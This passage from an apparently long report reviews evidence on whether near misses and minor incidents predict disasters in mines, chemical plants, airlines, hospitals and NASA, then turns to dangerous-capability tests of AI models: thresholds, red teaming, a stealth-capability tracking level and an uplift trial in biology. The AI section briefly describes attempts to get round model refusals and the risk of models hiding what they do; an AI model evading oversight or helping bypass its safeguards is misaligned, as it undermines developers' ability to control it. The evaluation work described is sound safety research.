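Most of the apparent effect of disabling injuries disappears after adjusting for hours worked and other events. A mine that worked twice as many hours as another with the same event counts had about 70% higher odds of a death. A count that ignores size would therefore mostly identify large mines.

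The adjusted effect of each near miss is small, but it accumulates. One more near miss raises a risk of 1 in 300 to about 1 in 294, a change no manager would notice. Ten more raise the odds by 22%.

Yorio and Moore equate one disabling injury with about 83 near misses, a figure reached by dividing the percentage increases in odds. But odds ratios multiply, so one disabling injury would have the same effect as about 25 near misses on their unadjusted figures, or about 16 on their adjusted ones. Because the ratio varies so much, a fixed one like Heinrich's is of little use for forecasting, and Yorio and Moore reject the idea of a fixed ratio.

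They also sorted the mines by the total number of working days lost to injuries. After they adjusted for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no different from mines that lost none. This looks more like Heinrich's triangle, but the researchers chose the cut-off points after trying several, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

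Near misses are the only category significantly linked to later deaths in every column of the table. The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both cover 2006 to 2012 and many of the same mines. Yorio and colleagues also found that near-miss reports were 67% more likely in the year after a death, while injuries did not change significantly. This is most likely because people at the mine became more willing to report near misses, so the count partly measures how much attention they pay to them.

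About three-quarters of the near misses in the earlier study were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Yorio and Moore point out that these could easily have killed someone. The near-miss count therefore reflects one deadly hazard more than general carelessness.

Nearly half the mines produced sand and gravel, mostly from open pits, which have no roof to fall. The statistical models adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, so some of the predictive power of near misses may come from identifying which mines are underground. If so, a list of underground mines would have provided part of the same warning before any roof fell.

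### Injury rates and major accidents at chemical plants

The explosion at Texas City made many people doubt that injury rates reveal anything about major accidents, but evidence from one refinery could not prove it. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea on 1,086 sites. It combined the injury and illness rate each site reported to OSHA with the accident history the site filed under the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program. The two agencies had no common identification number for sites, so the researchers matched the records by name and address.

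Between 1996 and 2000, 53 of the sites had a major accident, meaning one that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 in property damage. These sites had 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, 24% below the rate of 3.46 at the other sites. In a separate comparison, the rate was only 2% lower at the 95 sites where a chemical accident had injured somebody.

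The type of work explains the larger gap, which would otherwise suggest that workplaces with more everyday injuries are safer from disaster. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and enormous stocks. Across all the sites, the injury rate correlated at –0.44 with a measure of the chemical hazard.

When Elliott and colleagues then compared sites with similar hazards, they no longer found a statistically significant link between injury rates and accidents in either direction. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed to have more accidents that hurt people, but a pattern that strong would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers were also inconclusive.

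With only 53 major-accident sites, the study could easily have missed a modest link. It also measured injuries and accidents over the same five years, so it tested whether they were correlated, not whether one predicted the other. But a worker burned in a chemical release may be counted in both sets of figures. That overlap should have pushed the results towards a positive link, and the study still found no clear sign of one.

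Studies elsewhere have found the opposite of what Heinrich's triangle predicts. Yorio and colleagues cite research finding that construction firms that pushed already low injury numbers towards zero became more likely to have deaths, and that most US states with higher death rates at work had lower rates of nonfatal injury. Underreporting may account for much of this. A company can leave a sprained wrist out of its records far more easily than a death, and pressure for a low injury rate gives it a reason to do so.

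An injury rate counts small harms that have already happened, so its failure is evidence against using small harms to predict large ones. None of this is evidence against tracking hazards, which exist before anybody gets hurt. In the chemical plant data, the injury rate was misleading until the researchers took the hazard into account.

### How chemical inventories relate to accidents

The hazard measure uses the threshold quantities of the Risk Management Program, which are lower for more dangerous chemicals. For each listed chemical, the researchers divided the largest amount on site by the threshold and took the logarithm to base 2. They then added up the results:

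hazard score = sum of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ threshold quantity)

Suppose a plant holds up to 20,000 pounds of chlorine, eight times the threshold. Since 8 is 2³, the chlorine adds 3 points. Another chemical at four times its threshold adds 2 more, for a total of 5. A chemical held exactly at its threshold adds nothing, and doubling the stock of any one chemical adds 1 point regardless of the starting amount.

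The score first appeared in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, by Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003). It covered about 15,000 sites and their accidents from 1995 to 1999. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) set out the size of the effects in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*:

| Hazard score | Chance of at least one chemical accident in five years | Chance of at least one accident that injured a worker |
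|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | under 4% | about 3–4% |
| 50–150 | about 40% | about 30% |
| 300–400 | near 100% | 50–60% |

A score of 50 could come from ten chemicals, each at 32 times its threshold. Sites in the middle row were at least ten times as likely to have an accident as those in the top row. The estimates in the bottom row are the least certain. The score separated dangerous sites from safe ones more sharply than any count of minor events in the mine or chemical studies.

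A site with more chemicals has more tanks, pipes and valves that can leak, so its hazard score reflects the opportunities for an accident as well as the possible damage. Sites with higher scores also tend to have more employees. The chance of an accident rose from under 3% at sites with fewer than 10 employees to nearly 30% at sites with 1,000. Kleindorfer and colleagues conclude that the hazard matters in combination with a site's size and location.

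However, the study did not measure hazards before the accidents happened. Sites reported their inventories together with their accidents from the previous five years. About 23% of the accidents in that round of reports had no recorded consequences. Selection could also distort the results, because some companies avoided the rules by cutting their inventories below the thresholds, and others may have failed to file.

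The inventory was also a poor guide to changes in accident rates. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 sites that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Hazard scores at these sites rose significantly between the two filings, so anyone judging by inventory alone would have expected more accidents, but accident rates fell. Most of the fall was in accidents that injured employees or contractors, and accidents with consequences beyond the site did not decrease. The rules may have made plants safer, or companies may have changed what they reported.

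The results therefore support a limited use of hazard registers. A register can rank sites by hazard at a given time, which helps in deciding where to look first. It does not show whether the barriers against accidents are improving, and most of the sites listed will never have the accident it warns of. Only 7.7% of the sites in the first round of filings had any accident in the previous five years.

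A company's finances can also be a warning sign. In an analysis of 306 parent companies, a doubling of a company's debt relative to its equity was associated with a 12% higher risk of injury from chemical accidents at its plants the following year, after adjusting for hazard and size. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that heavily indebted companies have less reason to invest in preventing distant losses.

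### Airline incidents and passenger deaths

US investigators define an aviation accident as an event with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is less serious and often hurts nobody. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, compared the rates of nonfatal events at major US airlines with their passengers' risk of death per flight, using data from January 1990 to March 1996.

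| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | –0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | –0.21 |
| Accidents only | –0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | –0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death risks. The category of serious accidents leaves out turbulence, mishaps at the gate and other minor events. If those minor events had weakened a useful indicator, removing them should have raised the correlation, but Barnett noted that the indicator got worse.

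Incident rates did not track the risk of death over time either. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on US domestic flights doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), by Barnett and Alexander Wang, examines the role of chance in airline accident records. The large national airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, and passengers died in only 15 accidents. USAir made 19% of the flights, but when each accident is weighted by the share of its passengers killed, it had 53% of the losses. Even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have so large a share.

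The airlines' safety rankings also changed over time. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other airlines in this decade, but about one-fifth of theirs in the decade before. From 1997 to early 2000, no passengers died on USAir, while American Airlines, which had a perfect domestic record in the earlier period, had a fatal accident.

This makes the negative correlations hard to interpret. If the differences in death rates between airlines were mostly luck, even a good indicator could not have predicted them. The number of airlines was also small. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would need to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so –0.34 could easily be due to chance. The figures don't support the idea that airlines with more nonfatal events are more dangerous, but they are too weak to show that such airlines are safer.

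Reporting habits may explain part of the pattern. An airline that encourages its crews to report incidents will log more of them than an equally safe airline that does not. This explanation is less convincing for serious accidents, because substantial damage to an airliner is hard to hide.

Barnett and Wang conclude that nonfatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety. They still want safety specialists to investigate every one, because the details can help prevent a repeat. A near miss can therefore be worth recording even if the total number of near misses has no predictive value. In his later work, Barnett returned to nonfatal events but weighted them unequally.

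The same study found large and lasting differences in risk between places, and the route was a better guide to deaths than the airline. On international flights among rich democracies, the chance of dying was about 1 in 5 million. On flights between those countries and the developing world, it was about 1 in 600,000, whether the airline came from a rich country or a poor one. Barnett and Wang suggest that difficult flying conditions in developing countries may endanger every airline that goes there.

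Such tests have become harder as flying has become safer. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell to 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–2022. With so few deaths, it could take decades to confirm that even an excellent indicator of airline safety works.

### Surveys and records of process safety

Plants have tried to find indicators more closely tied to explosions and leaks than injury rates are, partly because a European review found management failures behind more than 85% of reported major accidents. That figure alone predicts little, since many plants with the same failures may never have had an accident. In *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006) explain that major accidents are so rare that it is hard to check whether a survey or an audit can identify badly managed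 plants. Injuries are common enough that researchers have tested surveys against them.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied process safety climate, or how employees perceive the rules and habits that prevent leaks and fires. They surveyed 7,728 workers at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer, who rated statements about matters such as whether their site did good routine housekeeping. They compared each site's average ratings with its records for the year before the survey and the year after.

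The housekeeping rating was the best predictor of the more serious environmental releases in the following year. The correlation was –0.42, so cleaner sites had fewer of them. The correlation with releases in the previous year was –0.28, which suggests that ratings also reflect what has already gone wrong. Sites where workers said that managers fixed problems promptly also had fewer releases in both years.

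Some of these results may be due to chance. The researchers tested 12 statements against eight measures of environmental incidents, giving 96 correlations. About five would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and seven were. Four of the seven concerned housekeeping, a more consistent pattern than chance usually produces, although the eight measures were not independent of each other.

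The study also could not test whether the survey predicted the most serious accidents, because those at the company's top severity level, which included property damage above $150,000, were too rare to include. At best, the survey predicted moderate leaks and small fires. None of its statements correlated significantly with near misses in the environmental category.

*Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023) compared a survey of 748 people at an oil and gas company in the Middle East with 940 process safety events there from 2009 to 2020. General safety climate, which covers everyday workplace safety, had no significant relationship with the events. Process safety climate, measured around the end of 2018, was related only to events in 2010, 2011 and 2013, and departments with more events in those years had better ratings. The researchers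 take this as a sign that the departments had since improved, but the ratings gave no warning of events after the survey.

Gaps in the records made the test harder. The researchers had to discard about a third of the 1,834 events the company had logged, mostly because the entries did not name a department or were too vague to show what had happened.

Norwegian researchers had better results offshore. Yorio and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet of safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks (escapes of oil or gas that could ignite), which covered 2,188 workers on 28 installations. Workers' ratings of the safety climate predicted leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and leaks in the previous 12 months predicted the ratings. A gas leak is much more closely related to an explosion than a twisted ankle is. But the study did not test whether low ratings led to explosions,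 which were too rare to count on 28 installations.

### Which counts predicted severe harm

The results make more sense if Heinrich's claim about shared causes holds only within a single type of danger. In a 2015 study of 23,000 serious reportable incidents, cited by Yorio and colleagues, Bellamy concluded that frequent minor events can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only in the same hazard category. For example, small falls may help explain fatal falls, but not explosions.

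Counts of roof falls in mines had a weak but repeated link with later deaths, while disabling injuries in mines predicted deaths in only one of the two periods studied. Injury rates at chemical plants mostly record cuts, strains and slips, and they did not predict which sites would have major accidents. Airline incident totals, which mix many hazards together, did not predict crashes either, though crashes are so rare that even a good indicator might have failed. Process safety ratings had some success in predicting leaks and small fires but have not been tested against disasters.

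Chemical inventory had the strongest relationship with accidents of any measure in these studies, and a plant can record it before anyone is hurt. Once inventory is accounted for, the injury rate is no longer misleading, but it is still uninformative. This favours recording hazards, provided that the record keeps them separate from events and does not treat a growing inventory as proof of growing harm.

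None of these studies tested whether inventory and precursors together predict later disasters better than either does alone, which is the comparison that matters most. As a practical way to study such questions, Rosenthal and colleagues proposed selecting plants that had had a process accident and comparable plants that had not, then looking for differences in how they managed safety. This needs far fewer plants than waiting for rare accidents in a random sample, but it works only if the plants without accidents have kept equally good records.

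## How people judge and report near misses

A near miss enters the record only if somebody notices it, thinks it matters and reports it. Readers then have to interpret the record. People often make mistakes at both stages because an event that hurt nobody looks much like a success.

### Rating a manager who got lucky

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University's business school, define near misses more narrowly than the chemical industry does. They count only events in which chance helped prevent failure, which excludes a relief valve that opens as designed, an event CCPS counts.

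In the first experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, the manager skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

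Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went well, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed. But the manager had taken the same shortcuts in every version. The lucky mission also had more in common with the failed one than with the successful one, because the flaw proved real in both. Dillon and Tinsley see the good rating as a lost opportunity for the manager and the organisation to learn.

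Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, is not confined to near misses. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, used the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants learned either that the operation had succeeded or that it had failed, then rated the decision to operate from 3 (clearly correct) to –3 (inexcusable).

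If survivors gain the full five years, patients live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it. These averages were the same whether the patient lived or died, but participants still judged the decision more favorably when the patient lived. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports evidence of the same bias in how pilots judge past close calls.

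Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm or wait. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option of driving on.

Lowering a risk estimate after a near miss could be sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small. Suppose a flaw destroys either 1 in 10 missions or 1 in 100, and both rates are equally likely. The risk to the next mission is then 5.5%. One safe mission should lower that estimate only to 5.3%, and ten in a row to 3.5%. If the near miss reveals a previously unknown flaw, the estimate should go up.

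Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not account for the results. People with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, giving managers better statistics may not be enough to correct the mistake.

### A disaster that almost happened

The same near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) call a near miss resilient if people see it as a disaster that did not occur, and vulnerable if they see it as one that almost happened. In a resilient near miss, the system seems to have coped. Their scenarios included evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People thinking of resilient near misses took fewer precautions. Details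 that drew attention to how close the harm had come counteracted this effect.

Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. A resident may remember that the house was undamaged, or that a tree fell a metre from the bedroom. Both memories can be accurate, and neither changes how dangerous the next hurricane is. In an experiment by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), people with information about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance.

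Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that near misses mainly change how people imagine the consequences of a disaster, and have less effect on how likely they think one is. Two people who think a disaster is equally likely may therefore make different decisions. This means the wording of a safety record matters. The same event at a plant could be recorded as "relief valve opened, no release" or as "pressure reached the limit and one valve prevented a release."

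Whether a near miss shows resilience or luck depends on what prevented the harm. A plant was resilient if a valve opened as designed and a second valve was ready behind it, but lucky if the wind happened to carry the vapour away. A useful entry would record which barriers worked, which failed and what was left to chance, so that readers do not have to infer this from its tone.

Most of this evidence comes from choices about imaginary situations, and people do not always behave the same way in real ones. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that approached South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated for the first, Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year, whereas complacency after a harmless escape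 would have led fewer people to leave.

Organisations can also influence how their staff judge near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) found that messages from the organisation made both students and NASA managers more critical of near misses. It is less clear how long the effect lasts once the messages become familiar.

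### Which near misses airlines learn from

The US airline industry takes near misses more seriously than almost any other, so it is a demanding test of whether the bias persists outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. They used statistical models to compare each airline with itself over time and test whether it had fewer accidents after it or other airlines had experienced accidents and near misses.

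Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses without such signs. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires on board and ice on the wings, which have both caused accidents before, as examples of the obvious kind. Airlines tend to overlook near misses such as an aircraft rolling along the runway when it should be standing still, because this had yet to cause an accident.

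Peter Madsen, the study's lead author, advises airlines to look at events they once considered unacceptable but that now happen often. Each time such an event causes no harm, it seems more normal, which can hide the danger.

A less worrying explanation is that a type of event that has never caused an accident may be less dangerous. Fixing it would then prevent few accidents, even if the airline investigated every case. The study found that accidents did not fall after these events, but it did not show that the airlines ignored them. Accident rates are also a poor guide to passengers' risk of death, as Barnett found.

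### O-rings and foam

NASA lost two space shuttles after years of flying with faults that it had seen and come to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A departure from the design alarms people at first, but when nothing bad happens, they gradually come to expect it.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring, and they found more damage after later flights. The shuttle still returned safely each time. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* launched at about 2 °C, roughly 8 °C colder than any earlier launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

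The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, but managers overruled them. The discussion of past flights focused on those with damaged joints. Damage had occurred on one of the coldest days and on a warm one, so temperature did not seem to matter much.

The missing evidence came from the flights without damage, which in this case made the warning much clearer. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found damage on only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 19 °C or above, but on all four flights at 17 °C or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

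Near misses can make a danger seem smaller, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam the size of a briefcase came off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. NASA had designed the heat shield on the assumption that nothing would hit it. According to Engineers Ireland, video and inspections had shown debris hitting and damaging the shield on earlier flights, but NASA classed those missions as successes and came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue.

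The board that investigated *Columbia* found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. More than 60 flights had the same warning sign, and only one of them ended in disaster because of it. The warning looks obvious in hindsight, but before the accident, a manager who grounded the fleet over a foam strike would have been acting on something that happened on most flights.

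A more specific warning was available. Foam is known to have come off a ramp near the front of the tank on seven flights, including *Columbia*'s last. One disaster in seven is a far higher rate than one in more than 60, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Investigators found two of the seven losses only when they searched old pictures after the accident, which is partly why the warning looked stronger afterwards. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School uses the *Columbia* foam strike as an example of an "ambiguous risk", according to Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous threats*.

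None of this excuses NASA. Debris was hitting a heat shield that could not safely take a large blow, and engineers could have tested how large a blow it would survive before a disaster happened. That argument depends on physics, so it would be just as strong if every shuttle had landed safely.

### Why investigations make warnings look clearer

Investigations usually begin with a disaster and work backwards. In a 2011 article quoted by Mistake Bank (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported that multiple near misses had preceded "every disaster and business crisis we studied". Like the evidence from Texas City, this leaves out companies that had the same warnings but no disaster. If nearly every large company has near misses, near misses will precede nearly every disaster.

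Hindsight also affects which events people call warnings. A refinery or a space programme produces thousands of reports. After an accident, investigators know which part failed, so they can pick out the dozen reports that mention it and arrange them in order. The people who received those reports saw them mixed in with all the others.

Another example from the 2011 article shows how comparison cases help. In 2009 a Lexus made by Toyota accelerated out of control and crashed, killing the people inside. Engineers Ireland reports that acceleration complaints rose from less than 10% of all complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009. For the Honda Accord, the share typically stayed below 10%. The Honda figure strengthens the evidence by showing an ordinary level of acceleration complaints.

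Even so, the comparison was chosen after the crash. News of a fatal crash also leads more drivers to complain, which would inflate the figure for 2009. Investigators linked the crash to a floor mat that had trapped the pedal, whereas the complaints had seemed to point to the accelerator system Toyota introduced in 2001.

Deciding in advance what counts as abnormal helps protect against hindsight. Engineers Ireland recommends recording deviations, which are measured differences between expected and actual performance, because people can argue about whether an event was a small failure but not about whether a reading was over the limit. Électricité de France, which runs nuclear plants, tracks anything even slightly out of the ordinary. Recording deviations works only if somebody sets the limit, which nobody had done for the overfilled tower at Texas City. It also captures many harmless deviations,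 but those are the cases that investigations leave out.

### More reports may mean more danger or more honesty

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 medication errors a year and its staff report 10% of them, while Hospital B has 500 and its staff report 40%. Hospital B is safer but will log 200 errors, compared with 100 at Hospital A. If Hospital A then persuades its staff to report 30%, its total will triple without any patient being worse off.

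In the 1990s, Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, the opposite of what she expected. A research assistant who did not know the survey results then visited the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. The better teams had probably been catching and reporting more errors, although eight units are too few to be sure.

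A later study, by Hutchinson and colleagues in 2009, covered far more hospitals. It compared English acute hospitals' incident reporting rates with other measures of their safety. It found no apparent link between reporting rates and standardised mortality, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its mix of patients. But reporting rates tended to be higher where staff surveys indicated a better safety culture. These results suggest that a regulator who penalised the hospitals with the most reports would not be targeting those with the most excess deaths, and might be punishing the most open ones.

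Most deaths in hospital have nothing to do with errors, so mortality is a crude measure of safety. Incident reports could therefore still contain information about danger, even though their total is not linked to mortality. The lack of a link does show that the total is a poor way to rank hospitals.

Willingness to report also depends on the kind of event. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) studied near misses in radiation treatment for cancer. Psychological safety, the shared belief that it is safe to speak up, had a stronger effect on reporting when a near miss had come closer to harming the patient. A department where people are afraid to speak up may therefore fail to record its most serious near misses while still recording trivial ones. Its log would then understate both the number of near misses and their severity.

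Removing the threat of punishment can quickly increase the number of reports. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Controllers had previously filed perhaps one or two reports a month, but they filed more than 900 in the first year under the new law. Someone looking only at a graph of the reports could have wrongly concluded that Danish airspace had suddenly become many times more dangerous.

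Setting a target for near misses pushes the count toward the target, so the total no longer measures what it did before. A manager with a bonus for fewer near misses can repair equipment or discourage reports, and discouraging reports is easier. If managers must instead collect ten near misses a month, they will find ten, even if some are minor hazards such as loose carpets.

Researchers can sometimes separate changes in danger from changes in willingness to report. Flight recorders log a badly flown approach whether or not the pilots mention it, so an airline can check what share of such approaches its crews report. If reports double while the recorded number stays the same, the crews have become more open. Counts of serious events that are hard to hide can provide a similar check. Without one, researchers can't be sure whether danger is rising or falling.

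US aviation shows that voluntary reports can be useful when nobody treats them as a measure of danger. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

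The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that can suspend their licences. Staff remove names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. LSE's review of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book on airline safety investigators, also stresses the importance of rules that make errors easier to report.

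The protection from penalties gives pilots a reason to report their own violations, so these are probably overrepresented. The system's managers warn users not to use the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. This limitation would not have mattered in 1974, when a single report about a mountain, sent to every airline, might have saved 92 lives. A technology-policy researcher suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that people who work in AI could learn a lot from how this system handles near misses.

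## What tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure

Near-miss records depend on people choosing to report what happened, but AI developers can look for hazards directly by testing a model before they release it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Any record of AI hazards would rely heavily on these tests, so its value depends on how closely their results match the real danger.

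### From a threat model to a threshold

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster. When it introduced its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said its researchers study how a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm. The company calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. It is a type of capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

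Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas where the company thinks severe risks are most likely: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. The company is also exploring how to handle misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Testers then write tasks that stand in for steps along the path to harm. If the threat is an attack on a company's computers, one task might be to break into a practice network. Testers try to get the model's best performance, which is known as elicitation, because a real attacker may have months to learn how to use the model well. Google DeepMind, for example, aims to give its models suitable scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Finally, the testers score the results and compare them with the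 threshold.

Models can improve between rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next round. Suppose a model at the critical level would solve 80% of the tasks, and scores have been rising by 20 percentage points per round. The alert threshold would have to be 60% or lower to give any warning.

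Gemini 3.1 Pro has passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in AI companies' published documents, Google's model card places it below the critical level and lists its safeguards as active. European rules for chlorine have a similar two-step structure.

Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework on April 17, 2026 to add another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. A model that reaches a tracked level must be assessed and given proportionate safeguards before it reaches the critical level, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to recognise its circumstances.

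### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, compares the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

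Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It allows only vetted people and organisations to use Mythos 5.1 directly. It released another model, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. The card therefore covers the hazard, the barriers and part of the exposure.

Anthropic had also judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A database that recorded only "below CB-2" would not distinguish Mythos 5 from a model far below the threshold.

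### What each kind of test leaves out

Developers combine several kinds of test. The biology section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, includes question sets, long virology tasks, a trial with human participants and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

Question sets are the quickest to run, but they mainly measure knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get around its refusals, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Across models, the correlations between the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, so a knowledge score is a weak guide to the other two. The paper defines a dangerous capability as a potential for harm and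 warns that knowledge alone overstates the risk.

Agent tasks require a model to carry out many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. They test whether a model can apply its knowledge and recover from mistakes. But a model that designs an experiment on a computer has not obtained any materials or handled them safely. More of the work in cybersecurity happens on a computer, so an agent task can come closer to a real attack, though a practice network may lack defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

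In red teaming, people try to get harmful output from a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that these exercises usually stop once harmful content appears, before anyone finds out whether a user could act on it. Red teams also seldom check what that user could have achieved with a search engine instead.

Trials with human participants make that comparison. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. They express uplift as a ratio:

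uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the ratio of the success rates is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. However, a single success in a small trial could produce an infinite ratio.

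In the most realistic test, a team would carry out every stage of an attack with safe substitutes. Researchers cannot ethically run such a test with a real weapon. Even a perfect test would not show how many people want to carry out an attack, or whether the police would stop them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has the most informative uplift trials so far. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks' access to a fully equipped laboratory. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

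An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

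The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table compares the results with two predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption, core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
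| Actual result, core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Actual result, growing cells (one of the core tasks) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

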